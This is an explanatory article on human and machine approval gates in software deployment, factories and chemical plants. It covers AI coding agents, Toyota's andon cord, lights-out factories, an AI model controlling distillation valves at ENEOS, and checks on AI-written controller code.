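# Human review and approval gates in automated software and industrial processes

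## What a review or approval gate is

A review or approval gate is a point in a process that work cannot pass until a person or a machine has approved it. Factories, chemical plants, medicine makers and software companies all use gates, some of them in processes that could run without people. In software, whether to keep them has become a practical question because AI systems now write a large share of the code. Anthropic's AI model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. People can read all of an agent's changes, only the riskier ones, or none.

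Two examples, a bug fix that an AI writes and a small adjustment to a valve, show where a person could step in between a proposal and its effect.

### The path of a code change

Suppose a developer asks Copilot cloud agent, the coding agent of GitHub, to correct how an online shop calculates refunds. GitHub is a site where many teams keep their code. The request is already a human decision, and only people with write access to the code can start the agent, according to GitHub's guide to the agent's risks. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and cannot upload its work anywhere else. Before it finishes, it scans its code for security flaws and has an AI reviewer check the work.

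The finished work becomes a pull request, a proposed change that others check before anyone merges it into the main code. At this stage a person can again decide whether the work goes forward. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes a process in which the developer chooses whether to create a pull request or discard the work. In GitHub's guide, the agent opens a draft pull request but cannot mark it as ready for review.

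Automated tests come next. These short programs run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. By default, GitHub does not run its automated workflows, including tests, on the agent's changes until someone with write access clicks a button, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets that a bad change could expose.

A colleague then reads the change. If the team requires approvals, the developer who gave the agent the job cannot provide a required approval, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that developer to find another reviewer. This is separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be its only approver. After the required approvals, a person merges the change, which adds it to the team's shared code.

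Deployment puts the merged code onto the machines that serve customers, and a team can require a person's approval for this step too. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the team can name up to six users or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve before the deployment goes ahead. It can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it.

At Amazon's cloud division, a colleague's review is normally the last manual approval before a change reaches customers. AWS (2021) described this process in comments to the US standards institute NIST that reproduce an engineer's article from 2020. After the merge, a chain of automated steps called a pipeline builds the code, tests it in several practice environments and releases it to a small share of machines, widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage starts with a single machine or similar unit, which typically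 handles at most ten percent of a region's requests. The pipeline waits at least an hour there before continuing, and at least twelve hours after the first region. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

Monitoring runs throughout. If error rates or response times cross a threshold, an alarm makes the pipeline reinstall the previous version and pages the engineer on call, who often finds the rollback already under way. Someone may then write a revert, which undoes the change in the code itself. Developers can still override some of the pipeline's blocks to recover from a serious fault, and the organisation's Principal Engineers, a senior grade, must scrutinise an urgent change before a team shortens the waits. The figures are six years old, but AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* still recommends automating every deployment, with waiting time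 between releases and automatic rollback.

### The path of a valve adjustment

A chemical reactor that should stay at 80 °C might drift to 83 °C. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the target, called the set point, calculates a correction, and sends a command to an actuator, here a valve on the cooling-water line. The valve opens a little, the reactor cools, and the sensor measures again. NIST's 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems calls this cycle a control loop. Under closed-loop control, the controller sets the valve without a person entering the settings, while in manual mode people control the process entirely.

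A person can sometimes approve each movement of the valve, as when software calculates the setting and an operator enters it. But control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and no one could keep up with the fastest. Operators and engineers therefore usually make broader decisions from a screen in the control room. They choose the set point and adjust the controller's rules, and each decision governs every valve movement that follows.

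Suppose a cooling pump fails, the temperature climbs to 95 °C even though the valve is wide open, and an alarm sounds. If the alarm guards against a major accident, HSE, the UK's safety regulator, counts the operator's response as part of the alarm function, along with the sensor, the device that alerts the operator and the equipment through which the response takes effect. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets out this definition, and HSE credits a low-integrity function of this kind with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm needs a defined response and that the operator needs enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

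An interlock protects the plant if the operator does nothing or acts too late. It is a fixed mechanism, separate from the controller, that forces equipment into a safe state when a limit is crossed, for example by shutting off the feed to the reactor at 110 °C. In chemical works and refineries, the interlock is usually a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves. NIST explains that this system is often entirely independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in them cannot disable it. The interlock shuts equipment down without anyone's permission, though restarting the plant may well require approval.

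### Four questions about a gate

A step in a process is a gate if work stops there when nobody acts. In practice, gates often stop only ordinary staff. On GitHub, for example, administrators can force a deployment past the rules that block everyone else, unless the team has turned that ability off.

Everyday usage is looser than the definition, and people call many kinds of checkpoint a gate. Four questions sort them out.

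A review is part of a gate if it can block a change rather than only advise on it. Since September 2026, every review by GitHub's AI reviewer has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default, the assessment is advice that the team can ignore. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can change one setting so that the AI's approval counts toward the number the team requires. The same assessment then becomes part of a gate. The administrator can also limit which files the AI may approve.

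A check is a gate if it happens before a change takes effect. A colleague who reads a change before the merge can keep a mistake from reaching customers. Deferred review, in which a person reads the change after it is already in use, can only shorten the time that the mistake does harm. Staged rollout falls in between. When Amazon's pipeline waits an hour after deploying to the first machine, the check comes too late for the customers the change has already reached, but it is still a gate for everyone else.

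A gate can cover each item or the whole process once. GitHub's covers each item when a person must click to approve each run of the tests on its coding agent's work. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off that click for an entire repository. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the wait slowed feedback on whether the agent's work passed its tests. An administrator who turns off the click approves any number of test runs at once, much as an operator does by choosing a set point.

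The approver can be a person or a machine. A team can let an outside monitoring service approve its deployments automatically, or let an AI reviewer approve its code. It can also combine the two, for instance by using a risk score to decide which changes go to a person and which are approved by software.

A checkpoint meets the strict definition of a gate only if it blocks an action before the action takes effect. Gates differ in how much they cover and who approves. The table applies the questions to points along the two paths.

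| Point in the process | Blocks or advises | Before or after the effect | Covers | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click that lets tests run on an agent's change | Blocks | Before | Each item | Person |
| Administrator's decision to drop that click | Blocks | Before | Whole process once | Person |
| AI reviewer's assessment, default setting | Advises | Before | Each item | Machine |
| AI reviewer's approval, where it counts | Blocks | Before | Each item | Machine |
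| Colleague's required approval before merge | Blocks | Before | Each item | Person |
| Amazon's wait after the first machine | Blocks | After for a few customers, before for the rest | Each item | Machine |
| Operator entering a valve setting that software proposes | Blocks | Before | Each item | Person |
| Administrator reading an agent's logs | Advises | After | Either | Person |

### What is not a gate

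A test produces evidence about a change but does not block it on its own, so a developer can still merge after a failure. A team turns the test into a machine gate by configuring the pipeline to stop when the test fails. The gate is only as good as its tests, which is why Amazon's reviewers check whether a change has enough of them.

A gate holds work until a reviewer approves it. An interlock responds instead to the state of the equipment, so it may let a valve move freely for months and act only when the temperature crosses a limit. Some factories give workers on the line authority to stop a running process, but there too the process runs until somebody halts it.

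An audit examines records after the event. GitHub logs each of its agent's sessions and links every change to those logs, so an administrator can later find out who started a task and what the agent did. An audit may change later decisions, but it cannot stop one that has already taken effect. Organisations can use audits and gates together. In its 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises them to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the approvers still do the job properly.

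### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a person must act before the automated system's output takes effect, as when a merge requires a colleague's approval. If the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like the operator of a plant under closed-loop control, the human is "on the loop". Amazon's on-call engineer is a weaker case of being on the loop, since nobody actively watches most deployments and an alarm has to alert the engineer.

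Usage varies somewhat. NIST uses "human in the loop" where sensors only report to a monitoring station and a person decides what to do, such as sending guards to a forced door. That fits the definition, because nothing happens until the person acts. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI also list human-in-command, which concerns authority over whether and when to use a system at all. Engineers also have finer scales. The best known, by Thomas Sheridan and W. L. Verplank, runs from complete human control to complete computer control, and PetroWiki's *Levels of automation* applies it to oil and gas work.

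Suppose a team announces each change in a chat channel and ships it an hour later unless someone objects. GitHub has a timer for this, which can delay a deployment from one minute to thirty days. This arrangement is a delay with a veto, though it can feel like approval because people see the change and can stop it. The change ships even if nobody acts, so the humans are on the loop. If the change shipped only after someone said yes, a human would be in the loop, even if the same people promised to answer within the same hour.

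Writers on weapons make the same distinction. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five levels of control, with separate levels for programs that need a human to approve their choice of target and programs that give a human limited time to veto it. ICRAC, a group that campaigns for arms control, rejects both in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. It argues that operators asked for approval come to trust the computer's suggestion, and that a short veto window makes this worse and leaves no room for doubt. These objections don't fully apply to software, where a team can usually roll back a bad refund calculation, but short veto windows are still a problem. An hour to veto gives less protection at three in the morning than at three in the afternoon, and Amazon keeps its automatic deployments out of nights and weekends because engineers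 take longer to respond then.

Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that a person pays attention. The law firm DLA Piper, writing about European rules on automated decisions, warns that a governance document may place a person in the loop while the workflow gives that person too little time and information. The definition covers only who must act, so someone who clicks "approve" without reading still satisfies it.

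### Reasons for keeping people at gates

Those who want people at gates give five reasons:

- People catch errors, and the engineer Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, adds that an experienced reviewer's failure to understand a change is itself a finding.
- People can deal with the unforeseen, whereas most automated systems cannot accurately judge their own limits, a point that Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025) takes from the EU's data protection supervisor.
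- Somebody has to answer for the result, and the software engineer Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, who no longer thinks a human must read every line, still wants a person to own each decision to ship.
- The law sometimes demands it, as the EU's AI Act does by making human oversight a central requirement for high-risk AI systems.
- Gates keep people's knowledge of the system alive, since teams, as Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls, used to learn how their software fitted together by reading each other's changes.

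## Who may stop the line in an automated factory

On a Toyota assembly line, cars move to the next station without anyone's approval, and the line keeps moving unless a worker or a machine stops it. The principle behind this is jidoka, which Toyota loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects something abnormal stops itself, and a person then finds out what went wrong and decides what to do. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* distinguishes this "mechanical" jidoka from the human kind, in which a worker who notices something suspicious stops the flow.

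### From the loom to the andon cord

Jidoka began with a power loom that Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, developed in 1896. The loom stopped when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke. Without such a device, a loom would keep producing damaged fabric until somebody noticed. According to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, part of the company's official history, the model sold in 1905 also stopped when a lengthwise thread broke. Because nobody had to watch each loom constantly, one operator could run several.

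Toyota added andons to its car factories. An andon is a lamp or signboard that shows where a problem is. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces the first one to an engine machining line at what is now the Honsha plant, probably in 1957. It may not have had a cord. A worker who expected to fall behind pushed a button, which lit a yellow lamp. If the team could not catch up by a set point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped. Toyota soon fitted automated machining lines with the same lamps, which came on when a part failed to move through its section as expected.

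Ford had a cord for stopping the line before Toyota did. A 1931 book describes one above the conveyor at Ford's River Rouge plant in Michigan, where workers had a duty as well as permission to halt production. Toyota executives studied the plant in 1950. Lean Blog considers it plausible that they got the idea there, but has found no proof.

### What happens after a worker pulls the cord

In the popular version, one worker can stop the whole factory. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) corrects this with the help of *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, a manual by Liker and Meier. The sequence runs as follows:

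1. A worker sees a defect or falls behind, and pulls the cord. An alarm sounds and a yellow light shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving.
2. The team leader comes over. According to AllAboutLean, each leader looks after four or five operators, is usually within fifty feet of them and needs about fifteen seconds to arrive. A new car reaches the station every one to two minutes.
3. The two of them try to fix the problem before the line reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete work cycle. They have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. If they succeed, the leader pulls the cord again, the light goes back to green and the line never stops. Most pulls end this way.
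4. If they fail, the line stops at the fixed position, but only in that segment. Small buffers of cars between segments, worth about ten minutes at most, keep the neighbouring segments working for a while.

A Toyota booklet from 1992, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes at length, explains that the delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the stations synchronized. The delay also prevents a stop from interrupting other workers in the middle of a task, which could cause new mistakes.

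Unlike a gate, the cord lets a car move on if nobody checks it. Manabe, Heller and Marinov (2026), in *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments*, define jidoka as quality assurance that does not rely on inspection. Workers judge their own output while they produce it, or immediately afterwards, and don't pass a known defect to the next person. Separation of duties assumes nearly the opposite, that the person who did the work should not make the final decision on it.

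Toyota decided in 2007 to extend jidoka to its offices, where it works more like a gate. Staff split a job into single decisions and write down what information each one needs and what a good result looks like. Work moves forward only when it meets those criteria, though the person who did the work still judges whether it does.

The cord takes up a team leader's time only when something seems wrong, but a lack of pulls is hard to interpret. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Ford had bought the cords and created team leaders to answer them, but Liker told Lean Blog that the company's finance department then threatened to abolish the role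 unless team leaders proved their value. The counts don't measure how many defects got through at either plant, but it is very hard to believe that Ford had a thousand times fewer problems.

When a worker pulls the cord, a lamp lights up showing their station's number. If they let a defect pass, the consequences come later and affect someone else. Lean Blog therefore argues that the cord works only where supervisors respond well, even to a worker who is wrong twice in a row.

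### Factories that run unattended

Jidoka at the assembly line needs someone close enough to respond quickly. In a "lights-out" or "dark" factory, a name some software teams have since borrowed, machines run for hours or weeks with nobody on the floor. The trade magazine Assembly strictly defines such a factory as one where human hands never touch the product during manufacturing, but most real examples don't meet that definition.

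FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to build robots in unattended production since 2001. The factory is usually said to build about 50 robots a day and run for up to 30 days without supervision. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the US trade association AMT, presents these figures as current, and Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) attributes them to "one estimate". But New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* credits them to CNN Money and dates them to 2003, so they are weak evidence about the factory today. People still maintain, program and supervise the robots, according to Industrial Automation India, which specifies that the maintenance is preventive.

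The phone maker Xiaomi opened its plant in Changping, Beijing, in July 2024. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated", and New Atlas reported that no humans worked on the production lines. The same article mentions a company video that shows a few people working in the factory's "war room". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that the whole line is 81% automated and that people still supervise and maintain it. Both percentages could be accurate, because Xiaomi decides which processes count as "key".

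SlashGear also corrects Xiaomi's claim of one phone per second to one every 3.15 seconds. That rate matches the company's own figure of 10 million phones a year, assuming nonstop production, so SlashGear checked Xiaomi's arithmetic and not the factory's actual output. The 81% figure also comes from Xiaomi, and neither outlet describes a visit to the plant.

The German company MTU makes parts for jet engines. *Automated airfoil production paves way to the smart factory* (Weidemann, 2022), an article in MTU's magazine, describes five machines and a robot that can produce turbine blades and vanes unattended for up to 66 hours. MTU chose that figure because it covers a weekend, roughly from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. The robot clamps the parts, and the cell changes its own drills and milling cutters. Employees still load the racks with unfinished blanks, mount and remove the grinding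 wheels, and finish the parts by hand, though MTU planned to automate the finishing too. Changing the wheels is an important task because grinding makes up 95% of the steps in making a blade.

According to Liebherr, a supplier, one employee on an MTU blade line now looks after four automatic grinding cells, where one person used to operate one or two machines. Toyoda's looms also let one person look after more machines.

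By 2023, Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic valves and actuators, had been running metal-turning machines unattended through nights and weekends for 18 years. According to Machine Design, the day shift sets up each job and proves that it works. Feeders then supply metal bars, robots collect the finished parts and cameras check their dimensions. If a tool breaks, the system can shut the machine down or set the suspect parts aside and carry on.

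In the early years, a machine that stopped would automatically phone an employee, who got out of bed and drove in. Operators now check an app from home and decide whether the trip is worthwhile, a remote version of the team leader's role in jidoka. Kevin Cradduck, the director of operations, says he wouldn't go in for a machine that had only two hours of work left.

### Tesla's attempt to automate car assembly

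Tesla tried something harder with its Model 3, because assembling a car involves many more kinds of parts and movements than grinding a blade. It simplified the car to suit the machines. In its first-quarter shareholder letter, Tesla (2018) reported fewer than 50 steps in general assembly, about 70% fewer than on a conventional line, and one standard body frame, compared with more than 80 for the Model S. Machines welded the bodies, joined the battery pack to the car, and installed the seats, wheels and instrument panel.

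Tesla's production still fell far behind, missing its target of 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter, SupplyChainBrain reported. When CBS asked Elon Musk, the chief executive, whether robots had slowed production, he said they had. He also said Tesla had got rid of a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, according to Business Standard. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* that he repeated the admission on Twitter.

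Tesla reduced automation less than those remarks suggest. In its letter, the company conceded that it had added "too much automation too quickly" and said it had temporarily brought back manual or semi-automated work in portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials, and two steps of general assembly. Welding and most other work stayed automated.

On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk described the now widely cited "fluffer bot", which used a camera system to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It often failed to pick up a mat or put it in the wrong place, and the line kept breaking down. Tesla then compared cabin noise in a car with the mat and one without, found no difference, and concluded that it didn't need the part. Musk added that the technicians who kept the robot running cost far more than placing the mats by hand would have.

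Engineers would have caught this problem by following Toyota's advice to do a job by hand first, remove the waste and learn what an abnormality looks like, and only then build the machine.

A second failure was more about reliability. Tesla (2018) explained in its second-quarter letter that its main assembly line, GA3, depended on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the cars, and that the lifters were out of service too often. Tesla quickly built another line, GA4, with a layout and processes similar to those used for its older models. It reported roughly equal quality and cost on the two lines. General assembly, excluding components, made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, so even perfect automation there would have saved little.

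Max Warburton, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, had predicted trouble a month before Musk's admission. He wrote that automation in final assembly "doesn't work", and that Volkswagen and General Motors had also tried it and failed. Tesla's later factories partly support his view. Teslarati reports that general assembly at Tesla's plant near Berlin has more than 20 automated stations, yet over 1,000 people work there at any time.

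Tesla redesigned the whole process for the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla shares first video of Cybercab's unboxed manufacturing process*, describes footage of modules coming together in parallel. DoNews' *特斯拉Cybercab深度解析* (2026), a machine-written summary of a video tour of the plant, reports that final assembly has 25 stations and is 78% automated. That source is weak, but if the 78% figure is roughly right, "doesn't work" was too sweeping. Humanoid robots have not yet taken over the remaining work. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk does not expect Tesla to make a useful version of its Optimus robot at scale until around the end of 2027.

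### Why people stay, and where they could leave

Nieves (2026), in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, argues that factories keep people because products vary, unexpected defects turn up and new products need adjustments at launch. People also troubleshoot the machines. Nieves runs a robotics company, so he has no obvious interest in understating what robots can do. *The lights-out factory* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, also cites product variants, along with flexible parts such as cables and tubes, as the reason assembly is the bottleneck. Tesla's experience with fluff fits this well.

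The unattended plants show that the argument applies less widely than it seems to, for example where products vary. Roland Berger expects lights-out shifts mainly in machining and moulding with high volumes and few variants, but Fabco-Air runs them while making many different products in small numbers. Its products change between jobs, when the day shift is there to set up the machines, and every part within a job is the same. MTU also works in batches of only 70 to 120 pieces.

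Exceptions don't always require someone on the spot either. If the machine can detect a problem and stop safely, or set the doubtful parts aside, the problem can wait until morning. Repair is the strongest of the three reasons, since FANUC, Xiaomi and Fabco-Air all still need maintenance staff, but it doesn't explain why anyone would have to stand beside a working machine.

These factories could run without people for a night or a month for several reasons. The parts are rigid, so a robot can grip and clamp them. Sensors or cameras can check important features of the finished part, such as its dimensions. The machine can store enough material and tools for the whole run. A stop also does little harm. One idle lathe in Florida loses a few hours of output, while a stopped segment of a car line starts to hold up neighbouring segments within about ten minutes.

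During the unattended hours, nobody approves parts one by one. People approve the set-up beforehand and deal with stops afterwards. In between, the machine stops only for faults it can detect. Toyoda's loom, for example, stopped when a thread broke but would not have stopped if it was weaving the wrong pattern.

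## From AI advice to AI control in a process plant

Many chemical processes run around the clock, and operators adjust them as conditions change. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, operators used to adjust two valves on one tower about every 15 minutes. For six months, an AI model proposed settings for those valves, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The plant then removed this approval gate, and the model has controlled the valves itself since 2022.

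### Two valves on one tower

The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by distillation, which separates substances by their boiling points. The substances in this tower boil at similar temperatures, so they separate well only under steady conditions. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, changes in the liquid level can harm product quality. Some of the tower's heat is waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which is expensive. Operators had to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

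The standard automatic method is PID control, which calculates each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Yokogawa (2022), announcing the first results, explains that PID handles several simultaneous disturbances and frequent changes of target poorly. Advanced process control, or APC, adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sets the targets for the PID loops. APC has trouble with rapid vaporisation and with large changes in the raw material. Yokogawa had an interest in stressing these weaknesses, but the plant's staff also say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with APC and their ordinary control system.

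The plant turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results, and learns which actions earn the highest total over time. Engineers decide what to reward, and can include conflicting aims, such as a steady level and low steam use, between which the program must find a compromise. Yokogawa developed the algorithm it used with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. The algorithm sets the valves directly and can move both at once, which a plant employee said no human could do.

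### Four stages of handing over control

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The team first built a simulator of the plant and trained the model there, because letting it learn by trial and error on a real tower full of flammable hydrocarbons would have been reckless.

Engineers then reviewed what the model had learned. They ran it on records of past operation to see whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They also checked it against live data, looking at product quality and asking whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the team retrained the model if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

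For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, said that the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that period allows for roughly 17,500 decisions. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports how many recommendations the operators rejected, which another plant would want to know before copying the method.

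On 17 January 2022 the plant switched to closed-loop control. Rule-based limits restricted what the model could do, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Operators could switch the model off and return to ordinary control at any time.

Operators could switch the AI off, but they did not always feel free to do so. During the first 35 days, they phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop it, because they were nervous when it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A Toyota worker can pull the andon cord without asking permission. The process at Yokkaichi was slow enough to allow a phone call, and the interlocks didn't depend on the answer, but in a faster process an operator who asks first may be too late.

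### What the companies report

The model ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,400 times in that period. Over roughly the next year, the model kept the process stable through seasonal temperature differences of about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

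The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a note in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The figure therefore doesn't apply to the plant's other steam use, which the model does not control.

All these figures come from the two companies. Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article, which reports on a talk at Yokogawa's own customer conference, and the Japanese government subsidised the original test. The steam figure is a before-and-after comparison of the tower, so it cannot show how much a better conventional controller or more attention from operators would have saved. ENEOS also chose a tower where conventional control had failed, and Sakura advises against replacing PID or APC where they already work well. The four years of use are better evidence than the steam figure, because ENEOS would have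 had to pay for spoiled butadiene and could easily have returned to manual control.

### The security agencies' advice

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

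CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If an AI system only gives advice, such as when to service a generator, staff can put its recommendations through their existing change management process. If an AI system updates the control logic itself, CISA recommends adding points where a human must step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant falls back to control without AI, and make sure every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

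CISA gives several reasons:

- Trouble can escalate before operators become aware of it when AI influences control directly.
- AI systems may respond too slowly for the strict timing that some equipment needs.
- A model can drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, and changes to the production process can cause this.
- Engineers may be unable to explain a model's decision, which makes faults harder to diagnose and correct.
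- Language models can invent plausible but false information, so CISA says that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

The agencies also worry about operators losing their manual skills.

The first reason is a weaker argument for a human in the loop than it appears. Trouble escalates fastest in processes that move too quickly for a person to approve each step, so an automatic limit or an interlock has to contain it. In a slow process, such as the one at Yokkaichi, a person has time to approve each setting, but would also have more time to notice trouble and intervene if settings took effect without approval. The first reason supports human approval most clearly for actions that are infrequent and hard to reverse, such as a change to the control logic.

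Yokkaichi matches much of this advice, although the plant's test came almost four years before it. The team first tested the model away from the plant, and kept independent safety systems and a way to return to ordinary control. The one departure is that the model now controls the valves with a human only on the loop. CISA asks operators to "limit" such control rather than rule it out, so using it on one tower after a long trial is arguably consistent with the guidance.

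### Management of change

CISA can refer to an existing change management process because hazardous plants have had one for decades. The standard example is the US process safety rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), from the workplace safety regulator OSHA. It covers processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas in one location. Butadiene is a flammable gas, so a large enough tower like the one at Yokkaichi would fall under the rule if it were in the United States.

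The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any such change, the employer must address:

1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any modifications to operating procedures
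4. the time period needed for the change
5. who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process, or the affected part of it, starts up. If a modification is significant enough to alter the plant's documented safety information, a further review must confirm that everything is in order before hazardous chemicals enter the process. Under the rule, employers decide who authorises a change, and the section on changes does not require separation of duties.

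This gate applies only to changes to the process, not to its routine operation. The documented safety information includes upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures and flows. An operator can open a valve further within those limits without authorisation under this part of the rule, but an engineer who wants to raise a limit or rewire an interlock must go through the procedure first. One decision about a limit therefore covers thousands of adjustments, as one decision about a set point does.

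Handing two valves from an operator to an AI model would count as a change on any sensible reading of the rule, since it alters both the technology and the operating procedures, but the model's later valve movements would not. New versions of the model are harder to classify. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. This definition works well for a pump, but a retrained model might keep the level within 5% of its target, as the Yokkaichi model does, and so satisfy the same specification while moving the valves quite differently when the weather changes. It would be safer to treat every retrained model as a change.

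Yokkaichi has faced this situation. According to Yokogawa's case study, a new version of the model began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa stressed that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Both statements can be true if they concern different shutdowns, but they describe different risks, and neither account mentions a second period of manual entry for the new version. While building a later model, the staff said they could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work.

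### Checking AI-written code for controllers

AI can also change a plant by writing the program that a controller runs. Most of this work concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat a control loop many times a minute or a second, with each repetition called a scan. Engineers check such code before they load it, and recent studies suggest they should.

The simplest check is compilation, which translates the program into a form the machine can run and rejects it if the grammar is wrong. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 301 programming tasks, using four methods of generating code. They ran each program alongside a correct reference program and compared the outputs after every scan. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly.

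When outputs are checked less often, more errors go unnoticed. In a set of 157 faulty programs, Chen and colleagues missed 34 of the failures when they compared outputs at every fifth scan, and 98 when they compared only the last scan. One program was supposed to shift a row of stored bits along by one place, but it copied the new value into all of them. A reset two scans later hid the mistake, though in a plant two scans may be long enough to open the wrong valve.

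A program can also produce commands in the right order and still fail because of what the equipment does. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects AI-written programs to a simulated plant, where their commands move the equipment and its sensors feed back into the programs. In the opening example, a gripper must close on a part before a lift raises it. The program waits a fixed time and then starts the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, though still within its normal range, the lift rises without the part.

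OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, where independent jobs had to share equipment. Among cases whose programs passed a basic check of their format and connections, 37% still failed the task or broke a safety constraint. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so current success rates are probably higher. The simulator has not been compared with measurements from physical equipment. Better scores would not necessarily remove the most worrying failure, in which the code and the check contain the same mistake, making machine approval much less useful. In one case, an AI system wrote both a program and the properties used to check it. Both required confirmation that a receiver had the part before the gripper let go, although the receiver could not have the part until the gripper let go. The program passed its checks and then waited forever.

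*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter machine gate built at the appliance maker Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA. The AI reviews its code against the specification, compiles it and runs it with test inputs. Software outside the AI's control then compares each reported pass with the log, and any edit to the code cancels all earlier passes. This rule prevents the common mistake of approving one version and loading another. In a test with one model, the share of correct outputs rose from 23% with no checks to 54% with all of them.

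Even so, almost half of the outputs in that test were wrong or missing. Tu and colleagues also tried a formal checker, which tries to prove mathematically that a program has a required property. It reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of programs that contained timers, which are very common in industrial control. KUKA's engineers still test each program at the plant and lead its commissioning, the final trials before normal use. According to internal project reports, development time fell by an average of 45%.

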